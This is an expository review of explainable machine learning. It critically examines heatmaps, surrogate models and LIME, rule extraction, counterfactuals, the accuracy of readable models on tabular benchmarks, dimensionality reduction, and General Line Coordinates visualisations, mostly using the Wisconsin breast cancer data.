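The best argument for heatmaps is that they have exposed models that were right for the wrong reasons. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, named such models after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the questioner's face and could not answer without seeing it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the finding that networks can achieve high accuracy on a dataset by relying on confounding factors that are useless outside it. A heatmap can reveal this reliance when the marked pixels lie away from the object.

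The viewer's own concepts are an advantage here, although the survey treats the need for them as a gap in the explanation. Anyone can see that a caption in the corner of a photograph is not part of a boat. To test whether the network relies on the caption, one can simply remove it and run the network again, so even a rather unreliable heatmap can lead to a sound discovery.

A heatmap without suspicious regions is much weaker evidence about a model than a heatmap with them. Guided Backprop tends to outline the object whatever the network has learned, so its maps could make a bad model look good. Some cues also have no location. If the boats in a dataset are all in bright photographs, the network may rely on overall brightness, and no patch of the image will stand out.

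For the same reason, accuracy in locating objects is a doubtful measure of a heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the regions that Grad-CAM marked and counted a case as wrong if the box or the label was wrong. Grad-CAM located objects better than gradient maps of the same network, with an error of 56.5% against 61.1%. The network itself mislabelled 30.4% of the images. But if a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map will mark the water, and this test will count that as an error.

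Once somebody finds an irrelevant cue, they can discard the model or retrain it with a penalty for using the cue. Kovalerchuk and colleagues object that no user can check thousands of heatmaps by eye. Adding up the relevance scores helps. Montavon and colleagues describe an experiment that totalled the relevance inside the box around each object and compared it with the total for the rest of the image. Software can then sort the images by this comparison, though somebody has to draw the boxes first.

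### Attaching concepts to the marked regions

Adding up scores by region can also bring heatmaps closer to domain terms, if the regions have names that experts use. *LAYER* (2025) does this for a network that predicts myofascial low back pain from medical images. It adds up the scores within each layer of tissue to give doctors a ranking of the layers. It then fits a separate logistic regression for each layer to test whether a higher positive score is associated with higher odds of the condition.

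LAYER also includes a randomisation check, and treats a significant drop in the average size of the scores as confirmation that they depend on the trained weights. This criterion is lenient, because a random network could produce smaller scores throughout and still rank the tissue layers in the same order, and the ranking is what the doctor reads. The names of the tissue layers also come from outside the network. A high total for a muscle layer shows that the network used pixels there, but not whether it used the muscle's thickness, texture or some other property, which a doctor would still want to know.

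Earlier researchers tried to find the concepts inside the network. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe a method that trains each filter in the top convolutional layer to respond to one part of an object, such as a head. A decision tree then shows which parts contributed to a prediction, and how much. This answers the complaint about the mast more directly, because the explanation includes the part, so the viewer no longer has to supply it. Kovalerchuk and colleagues also discuss explanatory graphs, which arrange the part patterns from successive layers into a hierarchy. They warn that no such graph can recover a concept that the network never learned.

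### Text and time series

A heatmap over text colours words instead of pixels. Words already mean something to the reader, so the survey's objection to foreign terms is weaker here. However, the colours do not show how the words relate to each other. In "not good", both words may be important to a negative prediction, but colouring them does not show that "not" reverses "good".

LSTMVis, another tool in the survey, displays the activity of a network's hidden units as it processes text. A user selects a phrase such as "a little prince", and the software finds the units that respond strongly to it, then finds other phrases that activate the same units. Comparing the phrases may suggest what the units have in common. Kovalerchuk and colleagues ask why the activity should mean anything to the user, how to show relations between the marked elements, and how to measure whether the explanation is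 right.

For time series, Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe a 2019 study that adapted LRP, DeepLIFT, LIME and SHAP by treating each moment as a feature. The scores are shown as a strip of colour along the curve. The researchers also altered the series, for example by permuting it, and observed how the scores changed. Kovalerchuk and colleagues conclude that experts can do little more with relevance scores for moments than with those for pixels, because the scores remain black boxes.

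This problem is more serious in some domains than in others. Cardiologists have names for the waves in an electrocardiogram, so they can check a heatmap that marks the T wave. An engineer looking at the vibration of a pump may have no name for the marked stretch. Covering part of the input is also harder to interpret, because zero is often a meaningful reading. Setting ten seconds of a heart trace to zero removes the original signal but adds a flat line, which is itself an alarming finding.

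## Simpler models, rules and counterfactual cases

A rule describes what a model does with its inputs, which readers would have to work out from a list of scores or a heatmap. The usual way to get rules from a black-box model is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates it.

### Fitting a surrogate

A researcher fits the surrogate, such as a short decision tree or rule list, to the black box's outputs, then counts how often the two models agree on inputs that weren't used in the fitting. The comparison doesn't use the correct answers, so a surrogate that copies the black box's mistakes is a better surrogate than one that corrects them.

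The choice of inputs matters. The 683 complete Wisconsin cases are few for this purpose, but drawing each of the nine scores at random would mostly produce combinations that no patient has. A tree three tests deep has at most eight leaves, and it would waste some of them on such combinations.

Suppose the tree agrees with a network on 95% of the 683 cases. About 34 patients would then get an explanation of a decision that the network did not make. These errors may be unevenly spread. If all 34 were among the 239 malignant cases, the explanation would be wrong for 14% of those cases. The baseline for the 95% is the roughly 65% agreement that always answering "benign" would achieve.

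Software can run both models on the present case and withhold the rule if they disagree. This check takes little computation and catches these 34 patients, but it doesn't catch a rule that matches the network's answer but uses the wrong features.

Agreement can also fall sharply on new kinds of input. *Faithful to What?* (2025) tested this with a neural network that predicts Californian house prices and a linear surrogate fitted to imitate it. The training data covered only the middle 80% of incomes. On homes in the lowest-income tenth, agreement fell to 0.289, where 1 is perfect, because the network was highly nonlinear there. A user could not have predicted this drop from the agreement on ordinary homes alone.

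### LIME and the width of a neighbourhood

Around a single case x, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the black box, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of features g uses. L is the surrogate's error on altered copies z of the case, with nearer copies counting for more:

L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

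D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The objective has the same form as Søgaard's trade-off between closeness and brevity, but it measures closeness only near x.

The width can decide what the explanation says. Suppose a network's malignancy score depends on clump thickness as follows:

| Clump thickness | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

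For a patient with a thickness of 5, a line fitted to the model's outputs from 4 to 6 falls by 0.1 per point, while a line fitted with equal weights from 2 to 8 rises by about 0.14 per point. The first line describes small changes in thickness and the second describes large ones, but a doctor who sees only "thickness counts against malignancy" or "thickness counts towards it" cannot tell which kind of change the explanation describes.

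A surrogate's average error over the neighbourhood may also be a poor guide to its error at the case being explained. In one experiment in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the sampled points lay some way from the case, where the surrogate matched the model better than it did nearby. The average was correct for those points, but the surrogate's advantage over a simple reference predictor was markedly smaller close to the case. For LIME, the paper therefore also measured the disagreement between surrogate and model at the case itself, using 250 cases from an income dataset. It counted how often the surrogate returned a "probability" below 0 or above 1, which a linear model can easily do.

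### A theorem about single explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, states the weakness on new inputs as a theorem. It compares an explanation, used as a predictor, with the true relationship in the data. Their average losses (penalties for errors) differ by at most ε on the usual cases, but in some region A the explanation's loss is higher by at least δ on average. If cases from A replace a share λ of the usual ones, the explanation's extra loss is at least

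λδ − ε.

For example, suppose that an explanation is wrong for 5% of patients and the true rule is wrong for none. If those patients make up A, then δ is 1 and ε is 0.05. The hospital then opens a clinic for such patients, who replace a quarter of the hospital's previous cases. The theorem guarantees that the explanation's error rate will be at least 20 percentage points higher than the true rule's. The actual difference is 0.75 × 5% + 25%, or 28.75 percentage points. The same calculation works for a surrogate and a black box if the loss is their disagreement.

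Li concludes that no single explanation that simplifies a model can remain faithful under every distribution. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that there is a region A where the explanation is systematically wrong. An explanation that leaves out only a feature the model never uses is simpler than the model but has no such region. Another explanation may err only on impossible combinations of scores, in which case no shift that can occur will expose its errors. The theorem does show that an explanation with a region of systematic error can be unfaithful under some distributions even if it agrees well with the model on average.

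Li's other argument against single explanations comes from a simulation. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known linear formula with four features and trained five kinds of model on them, all with low error. Their SHAP importances differed, and one network reversed the order of the two least important features. Each set of importances could still be true of its own model. Li calls an explanation "faithful" if it is true of the borrowers, and the data alone do not show which set is.

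The proposed remedy is to collect many explanations that are close to the truth and support accurate predictions. Li calls this a Rashomon set, a term from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. A language model writes the explanations (50 by default) from differently worded prompts, with a random 20% of the features hidden each round. Software then keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations.

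The merged explanation is itself a single explanation, so the theorem applies to it too. Li replies that independent explanations err in different places, so the region where the majority is wrong shrinks as more explanations are added, and exposing it takes a larger shift. But here the same language model writes all the explanations from the same data, and a majority vote preserves any error that most of them share.

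*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate chosen to answer particular questions about a model. If several incompatible surrogates answer them equally well, the paper argues that a method should return all of them instead of merging them, much as a statistician reports a confidence interval. The full set is harder to read than a majority verdict, but a doctor would at least learn which claims are in dispute.

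### Turning a linear model into rules

Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider a weighted sum of unlike features meaningless, so they also use rules to make linear models interpretable. They replace the straight boundary between two classes with a staircase-shaped one and write each step as a rule in the features' own units.

Consider a model that assigns a case to class 1 when

2x₁ + x₂ − 10 > 0.

As x₁ goes from 2 to 3, the boundary for x₂ falls from 6 to 4. A single threshold at the midpoint gives the rule "if x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is above 5, then class 1, otherwise class 2". Within this strip, the rule and the model give different classes in two triangles, each 0.5 wide and 1 high, with a total area of 0.5. The case (2.1, 5.5) satisfies the rule, but its sum is −0.3, so the model puts it in class 2. The case (2.9, 4.6) fails the rule, but its sum is 0.4, so the model puts it in class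 1.

Two steps of half the width, with thresholds at 5.5 and 4.5, leave four triangles with a total area of 0.25. Halving the width therefore halves the total error and doubles the number of rules.

The number of rules grows much faster as features are added. With nine features, dividing eight of them into ten intervals each and setting a threshold on the ninth in each cell produces a hundred million rules in place of one equation. Because the Wisconsin scores take only ten values each, these rules could reproduce a linear model exactly, but there would be too many for anyone to read.

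Kovalerchuk and colleagues reply that software can generate the rule for the present case on the fly and show only that one. A user who wants to check the model beforehand can pick validation cases at random and judge whether the rules for those cases make sense.

This deals with the number of rules, provided the software also checks each rule against the model. For (2.9, 4.6), the wider step gives class 2 and the model gives class 1, so the software should narrow the step until they agree. The loss of the overall pattern is harder to repair. The equation shows that one unit of x₁ always offsets two units of x₂, but a single rule does not. The rule also gives a doctor no medical reason why the limit is 5 and not 6, because the 5 comes from the weighted sum that the rule was meant to replace. To avoid that, the boxes would have to come directly from the data, as hyperblocks do.

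Another way to handle the triangles is to raise the threshold from 5 to 6. The rule for class 1 is then never wrong in this strip, because any case with x₁ of at least 2 and x₂ above 6 lies beyond the boundary. A matching rule puts cases with x₂ below 4 in class 2. Neither rule applies between 4 and 6, so the rules are more accurate but cover fewer cases.

### Sufficient reasons

Sufficient reasons are the same cautious approach applied to a single case. They are sets of feature values that guarantee the output, and the minimal ones are the abductive explanations described in earlier sections.

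Suppose a model returns "malignant" if bare nuclei are abnormal, or if clump thickness and chromatin are both abnormal. For a patient with all three abnormal, one can find the sufficient reasons by holding some values fixed and trying every combination of the others.

| Values held fixed | Output as the rest vary | Sufficient reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Clump thickness | "Benign" if the other two are normal | No |
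| Chromatin | "Benign" if the other two are normal | No |
| Bare nuclei | Always "malignant" | Yes, minimal |
| Clump thickness and chromatin | Always "malignant" | Yes, minimal |
| Bare nuclei and clump thickness | Always "malignant" | Yes, but clump thickness is unnecessary |

A tool that reported only the shortest reason, bare nuclei alone, would be correct, but the doctor would not learn that the other two findings together were also enough. The complete list of minimal reasons also distinguishes the "and" model from the "or" model in the section on Shapley values, where each feature scored ½ in both. The "and" model has one reason with two features, and the "or" model has two reasons with one feature each.

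Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With two Wisconsin scores fixed and seven free, there are ten million inputs to check. For a linear model, it is enough to check the input with every free feature set to its least favourable value. In the model 2x₁ + x₂ − 10 > 0, with scores from 1 to 10, x₁ = 5 is sufficient by itself, because the sum is 1 even when x₂ = 1. For the case (3, 7), neither value is sufficient alone, because the sum can fall to −3 with only x₁ fixed and to −1 with only x₂ fixed. The sufficient reason is then the whole case. Cases near the decision boundary tend to need more of their features fixed, so their explanations are the longest.

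### Counterfactual cases

Given a case x, a counterfactual method looks for the nearest case x′ that the model treats differently:

minimise D(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

A counterfactual must change at least one value in every sufficient reason, because the output cannot change while any sufficient reason remains intact. For the patient in the table, bare nuclei must become normal, and so must either clump thickness or chromatin. This gives two nearest counterfactuals, each with two changes.

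Ties like this are common. In the linear model, the case (3, 5) has a sum of 1 and belongs to class 1. If the scores are whole numbers, a one-point change to either score, lowering x₁ to 2 or x₂ to 4, moves the case to class 2. One user would be told that x₁ made the difference, and another that x₂ did.

A 2018 method explains a misclassified case by generating the nearest case that falls in the correct class and displaying the differences between the two. Kovalerchuk and colleagues find the idea simple and attractive, and add that the new case can go into the training data to improve the model. But they object that the number of nearest cases grows exponentially with the number of features, and that two of these cases can have opposite values for the same feature, such as 5 and −5. Averaging the two gives 0, which makes the feature seem irrelevant.

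Blood potassium is a realistic example of the problem. Suppose a model accepts readings from 3.5 to 5.0 as normal and a patient's reading is 4.25. A rise of just over 0.75 would change the output, and so would a fall of the same size. The two explanations point in opposite directions, but both are true, and together they give the normal range. The objection therefore applies to picking one arbitrarily and presenting it as *the* explanation. It applies even more to averaging the two, which here gives the patient's own reading.

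Showing every nearest case is not always possible. If a model returns "malignant" when at least five of nine findings are abnormal, a patient with all nine has 126 nearest counterfactuals, one for each way of making five findings normal. The choice among them should be based on domain knowledge. A bank can leave out changes that an applicant cannot make, such as becoming younger. An expert can also decide how large a difference in each feature must be to matter, as Kovalerchuk and colleagues suggest for linear models. If a change of 2 in x₂ matters as much as a change of 1 in x₁, lowering x₂ from 5 to 4 is the smaller change, which breaks the tie in the linear example.

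### The accuracy of readable models

Rudin prefers readable models to explained black boxes. To encourage readable models, Rudin has proposed a rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the rule and predicts that it would rarely, if ever, allow a black box. Whether that is right depends on how much less accurate readable models are.

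*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) supports this. The study compared ten models on data from 442,067 Americans who had said in a telephone survey whether they had ever had a heart attack. One readable model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which learns a separate curve for each feature and for some pairs of features and adds up the results. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had a heart attack above a random person who has not. The EBM scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a model made of boosted trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained network. Even logistic regression scored 0.8405.

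The choice of features mattered far more. Every model lost about 0.05 when the researchers removed an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, two features that are usually consequences of the disease. TabICL took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the EBM took a tenth of a second.

The EBM also made a fault easier to trace. At the chosen threshold, the share of heart attacks it detected was about 13 percentage points lower for women than for men. Its learned terms showed that sex affected the predictions partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. Bin Tareaf and colleagues cut the gap to 1 point by editing those terms and adjusting the baseline for each sex. But separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, even on a black box.

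The loss of accuracy is larger on a wider range of data. For *TabArena*, a public ranking of models for tabular data, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates. Each model has an Elo rating, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten wins for every loss. A second measure, improvability, is the percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is lower than the model's own, averaged over the datasets (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) gives the standings for October 2026, with 99 entries.

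| Entry | Kind of model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained network | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | Boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned and combined | Readable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | Many trees | 1,000 | 28.0% |
| Linear model, tuned and combined | Readable, though disputed | 988 | 33.8% |

A "combined" entry pools several versions of the same model, which makes an EBM somewhat harder to read. The best single EBM configuration has a rating of 1,220.

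The Elo ratings imply that LightGBM beats the EBM on about 71% of datasets and that Kumo-Tabular beats it on about 98%. Elo counts narrow and large wins equally, so improvability is a better measure of how much accuracy a user would lose by choosing the EBM. If the EBM had an error of 10 on some dataset, the best method would typically have an error of about 8, and LightGBM would do only slightly better than the EBM. The claim that readable models are as accurate as others was therefore close to true while boosted trees were the standard, but it has become much weaker since pretrained networks for tables overtook them.

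These results favour one kind of readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen readable methods, without any black boxes, on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was reliably best at predicting classes, and the characteristics of a dataset gave little guidance about which method would do best on it. Anyone applying Rudin's rule to a diagnosis would therefore have to try several readable models before concluding that none is good enough. Even then, a failed search is not the proof required by the rule, which also does not define "similarly accurate".

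Billa and colleagues class EBMs as readable part by part (decomposable) but not as a whole (simulatable). Kovalerchuk and colleagues' objection to linear models would also apply to EBMs, because an EBM also adds up contributions from unlike features. The short rules they prefer were not among the sixteen models with which Erickson and colleagues launched the ranking, and the ranking includes no estimate of how much predictive performance would be lost by using those rules.

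Some researchers are trying to make the pretrained networks themselves easier to inspect. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) replaced the last layer of such a network so that each prediction is a weighted average of the known outcomes of training cases. On 55 datasets, the modified network performed about as well as existing networks of its kind. A doctor using it could look up which earlier patients counted most towards a prediction and what their diagnoses were. But the layers that compute how similar two patients are remain a black box.

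## Showing many-dimensional data in two dimensions

Kovalerchuk and colleagues would rather find a readable model by looking at the data than explain a black box afterwards. This is easy with two features. In one of their examples, the points of two classes form the two strokes of an X. Software that tries to separate the classes with a single straight line fails, but a plot shows that each class follows its own line. A patient with nine scores doesn't fit on such a plot. Such a case can be drawn either as a single point, which loses some of its values, or as a connected figure, which keeps them all but takes up more of the page.

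### One point per case

Principal component analysis (PCA) draws the points on two new axes. The first is the direction in which the cases vary most, and the second is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. A case's position on either axis is a weighted sum of its features, each measured from its average:

z = w₁(x₁ − mean₁) + ... + wₙ(xₙ − meanₙ).

Suppose PCA reduces two features, clump thickness and cell size, to one axis. If the two vary equally and tend to rise together, each gets a weight of about 0.71. A patient with scores of 8 and 4 and another with scores of 4 and 8 then get the same position on the axis, although they are 5.7 points apart. A third patient, with scores of 7 and 3, is 1.4 points from the first, and PCA draws them 1.4 points apart. PCA never draws two cases farther apart than they are, so a gap in the plot is real. But it can draw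 distant cases close together, so the cases in a cluster may not be similar.

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) in 2008. It tries to keep neighbours together and has no formula that leads from a patient's scores to a position. For every pair of cases it computes a similarity pᵢⱼ from their original distance, using a bell curve around each case. It adjusts the width of each curve so that every case has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. It then scatters points on the plane, gives each pair a second similarity qᵢⱼ, proportional to 1/(1 + distance²), and moves the points about to make

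Σ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

as small as possible. This sum penalises drawing close neighbours far apart much more than drawing distant cases close together, so the distances between groups are unreliable. The adjustable widths cause another distortion. A curve is narrow where cases are crowded and wide where they are sparse, so a tight group and a loose one can come out looking equally dense, and even an isolated case gets neighbours.

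Kovalerchuk and colleagues repeat such warnings, some of them from van der Maaten, that t-SNE may not help to find outliers and that the density of a cluster may mean nothing. They add that other researchers ignore the warnings and tell users that outliers are easy to spot in a t-SNE plot. They also show four plots of the same breast-ultrasound data, with 81 features per lesion, that look very different depending on whether PCA or t-SNE produced them and whether they have two dimensions or three.

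Their main objection is that neither method's axes have a direct meaning in the domain when the features measure different things. For PCA this is the same complaint they make about linear models, since a principal component is a weighted sum. But a reader can look up the weights, and if the first component gave the nine Wisconsin scores similar positive weights, a doctor could read that axis as overall abnormality, much as she reads an Apgar score. The complaint is stronger against t-SNE, because the sum it minimizes depends only on the distances between points. Rotating the whole plot would make it no better or worse, so "further to the right" has no medical meaning.

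A t-SNE plot can also be too coarse to show the differences between similar cases. A 2018 method explains a misclassified case using the nearest correctly classified one, and the researchers used t-SNE to show that the two were close. The points overlapped, which confirmed that the cases were close but hid the differences that were supposed to explain the misclassification.

### The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma

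Kovalerchuk and colleagues argue that these distortions are unavoidable, and they rest the argument on a theorem. Take any m points in a space of n dimensions and an error ε between 0 and 1. In the survey's version, the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that if

k > 8 ln(m) / ε²,

some linear map f into k dimensions satisfies

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

for every pair of points u and v. Here ‖u − v‖ is the distance between them, so ε limits the error in the squared distance.

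From this the survey concludes that keeping distance errors within about 30% takes more than 1,900 dimensions for just ten arbitrary points, and more than 4,500 for 300. The formula gives the following:

| Points | ε | Largest error in distance | Dimensions by the formula | Dimensions that always suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | About 5% | 1,843 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | About 16% | 205 | 9 |
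| 300 | 0.1 | About 5% | 4,564 | 299 |
| 300 | 0.3 | About 16% | 508 | 299 |

The survey's numbers evidently correspond to ε = 0.1. A stricter version of the formula, common in textbooks, gives 1,974 dimensions for ten points, which would account for "over 1900". But an ε of 0.1 keeps distances within 5%, not 30%. An ε of 0.51 is enough to keep them within 30%, and the formula then gives 71 dimensions.

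The last column of the table shows a more serious mistake. The lemma gives a number of dimensions that is *enough*, but the survey treats it as the number *needed*. Two points always lie on a line, three on a plane, and ten in a space of nine dimensions, with all their distances preserved exactly. The lemma is useful for compressing data because k doesn't depend on n. A thousand points with a million features each need no more dimensions than a thousand points with ten thousand. The lemma is irrelevant to the Wisconsin patients, whose nine scores fit into nine dimensions however many patients there are.

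The misreading has lasted. *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) cites the lemma as proof that reducing dimensions corrupts distances.

The conclusion still holds for a flat page, and simple geometry proves it. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from each other. Suppose four patients each have a 10 on a different feature and a 1 on the other eight. Every pair is then 12.7 units apart. But any four points in a plane include three that form an angle of at least 90 degrees or lie on a line, so the longest of the six distances between them is at least 1.41 times the shortest. A square achieves this minimum. The Wisconsin scale allows nine such patients, and placing all nine in a plane distorts their distances even more.

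In 2017 the computer scientists Kasper Green Larsen and Jelani Nelson proved a lower bound on the number of dimensions needed. For some sets of m points, every map that keeps the errors within ε needs a number of dimensions at least proportional to ln(m)/ε². The theorem requires ε to be larger than roughly 1/√m, which is about 0.32 for ten points. It therefore doesn't cover ten points with an error of 0.1, and is consistent with nine dimensions being enough in that case.

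All these limits concern the worst case. Data points that lie near a plane lose little when PCA flattens them, which can be checked by comparing the drawn distances with the original ones. Kovalerchuk and colleagues call for this check, writing that claims about similarity in a t-SNE plot hold only once someone has shown that the plot does not distort the distances for the data at hand.

Researchers don't always check whether points that are close together in a plot are also close in the original data. Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *High-Dimensional Data Classification in Concentric Coordinates*, show a t-SNE plot of 60,000 handwritten digits and circle the digits that landed among those of another class. They call these outliers artificial. Some probably are, but a badly written 4 may resemble the 9s around it, pixel by pixel. Looking up its nearest neighbours among the original images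 would show whether it does.

### One figure per case

Each point on a page can represent two numbers, so a display can keep all of a case's values by drawing several points for the case and connecting them. Parallel coordinates, the oldest widely used display of this kind, has one vertical axis per feature. *Visualization of multidimensional data with collocated paired coordinates and general line coordinates* (Kovalerchuk, 2014) treats it as one member of a large family, General Line Coordinates (GLC), in which the axes may overlap, bend or point in any direction.

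The survey's example is the case (3, 2, 1, 4, 2, 6). Plotting it takes six points in parallel coordinates but only three in paired coordinates, where each pair of values gives a point's horizontal and vertical position.

| Display | Points drawn | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel coordinates | Heights 3, 2, 1, 4, 2 and 6 on six axes | A zigzag of five segments |
| Collocated paired coordinates | (3, 2), (1, 4) and (2, 6) on one set of axes | An arrow up to the left, then one up to the right |
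| Shifted paired coordinates | The same pairs, each on its own axes | Two segments that both rise |
| Shifted, with other pairs | (2, 3), (1, 6) and (2, 4), each on its own axes | One segment that rises and one that falls |

In the shifted version, the axes for each new pair might start ten units further right. The three points would then be at (3, 2), (11, 4) and (22, 6) on the page.

Collocated paired coordinates suit features that come in natural pairs. The survey describes a trading study in which each arrow starts at the volume and price measure for one moment and ends at those for the next. An upward arrow shows a rise in the price measure, and a steep one shows a large profit. The researchers looked for squares in the plane where most arrows were of one kind. The direction of an arrow would mean nothing if features as different as blood pressure and cholesterol shared an axis.

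A collocated drawing can also lose some information unless its points have labels. A repeated pair leaves no visible mark, so the cases (3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4) and (3, 2, 1, 4, 1, 4) both appear as a single arrow from (3, 2) to (1, 4). This would happen very often with the Wisconsin data, where many benign patients score 1 on many consecutive features. Shifting the axes solves the problem.

In the first three displays, adding up the squared distances between matching points gives the squared distance between the original cases. This is possible in two dimensions because each case occupies several positions. But viewers have to add the distances by eye, and they do this poorly when two figures look alike but differ a little at every point.

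Another difficulty is that the shape depends on how the features are paired, as the last two rows of the table show. In *Decreasing Occlusion and Increasing Explanation in Interactive Visual Knowledge Discovery*, Gharawi (2018) counts 5,400 possible sequences of pairs for ten features and concludes that nobody could look through them all. The true number is 113,400, since there are 945 ways to split ten features into five pairs and 120 ways to order the pairs in each split. Gharawi lets software search for a good sequence, which makes even more sense with the larger number.

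### Drawing a linear model

The displays above show the data and leave the model out. GLC-L, which Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets (2017), in *Constructing Interactive Visual Classification, Clustering and Dimension Reduction Models for n-D Data*, developed into a set of classification tools, draws both. It turns each coefficient of a linear model into an angle:

1. Divide all the coefficients by the largest one, ignoring its sign, so that each result k lies between −1 and 1.
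2. Give each feature the angle whose cosine is |k|.
3. Draw each value as a segment of that length at that angle, starting where the previous segment ended. Segments with a positive k lean right and those with a negative k lean left.
4. Drop a vertical line from the end of the last segment to a horizontal axis.

Kovalerchuk and colleagues illustrate this with the case (1, 0.8, 1.2, 1). Suppose the model is 5x₁ + 10x₂ + 8x₃ − 6x₄.

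| Feature | Length | k | Angle | Moves sideways | Moves up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| x₂ | 0.8 | 1 | 0° | 0.80 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1.2 | 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| x₄ | 1 | −0.6 | 53.1°, leaning left | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| Total | | | | 1.66 | 2.39 |

The model's output is 16.6, but the endpoint falls at 1.66 on the horizontal axis because the first step divided everything by 10. If the model puts every case with an output above 15 in class 2, the boundary on the plot is a vertical line at 1.5, and this case ends just to the right of it.

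A flat segment moves the endpoint by its full length, while an upright one doesn't move it. Users can see which features matter and drag a segment to a new angle to try another model. However, the angles, like the coefficients, depend on the units used.

The figure shows more than the endpoint. The case (0, 1.66, 0, 0) also ends at 1.66, so the model gives it the same score as the first case, but its figure is a single flat line. Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets propose drawing an outline around the training figures of each class and trusting the model only for cases inside these outlines. A linear model returns an answer for any input, so a doctor should be wary of its answer for a patient whose figure lies far outside both outlines. This seems to be the best reason to draw the whole figure instead of just marking the score on a scale.

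The software finds the coefficients by trying random sets and keeping the most accurate one. Fifty tries were usually enough. On the Wisconsin data, Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets trained on a random 70% of the cases and tested on the other 30%. Over ten such runs, test accuracy averaged 96.96%. They compare this with 97.00% for a support vector machine in other researchers' ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set. The result is sound, but the accuracy comes from a weighted sum, so anyone who used the same coefficients without drawing a line would get the same accuracy. The data are also easy to classify, since one run's random sets were already 82% accurate on average.

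Their test on Parkinson's disease is less reliable because the data are 195 voice recordings from only 31 people. A random split will usually put recordings of the same person in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognising voices.

### Rectangles, polylines and digits

Gharawi used software to draw the Wisconsin cases in shifted paired coordinates and search for rectangles crossed mostly by cases of one class. The resulting rule uses three rectangles. It classifies a case as benign if its eighth and ninth scores fall in the first rectangle and its sixth and seventh fall in neither of the other two, and as malignant otherwise. If Gharawi numbered the features in the repository's order, the eighth and ninth scores are for nucleoli and mitoses, and the sixth and seventh are for bare nuclei and chromatin.

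The survey reports an accuracy of 93.60% "on all WBC data", meaning all 688 cases in Gharawi's version of the dataset. These include the 482 cases that the software used to find the rule, so the figure isn't a test on new patients. Gharawi separately reports 96.11% on the 206 cases held back. This is higher than the 92.53% on the training cases, which must be luck, and it comes from one random split. The errors matter more here than the average accuracy. The rule classifies 21 of the 240 malignant cases, nearly 9%, as benign.

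The rule is short and uses the original features, as Kovalerchuk and colleagues stress. But Gharawi states the limits on a rescaled range (one side of the first rectangle runs from 0.0734 to 0.1028), and a doctor would need them converted to scores from 1 to 10. Also, the only reason the rule gives for a malignant result is that the patient failed the test for benign.

In *Deep Learning of 2-D Images Representing n-D Data in General Line Coordinates*, Dovhalets, Kovalerchuk and colleagues (2018) gave the GLC-L figures to a neural network instead of a person. They drew each case as a separate 50-by-50-pixel image, so that no patient's line could cover another's, and trained a convolutional network on the images. For comparison, they trained a network on the original numbers. They evaluated both networks with ten-fold cross-validation.

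| Dataset | Classes | Network on the original data | Network on GLC-L images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 2 | 96.92% | 97.22% |
| White wine quality | 7 | 55.91% | 60.76% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 2 | 73.75% | 69.04% |
| Handwritten 0, 1 and 2 | 3 | 99.53% | 92.93% |

The survey repeats only the Wisconsin result. The gain of 0.3 percentage points amounts to about two patients out of 683, and Dovhalets and colleagues reported the best of ten sets of angles. Picking the best of ten could easily produce a gain of that size by itself. The images did much worse on the digits, unsurprisingly, since a digit is already a picture and stringing its 484 pixels into one line breaks up the shape.

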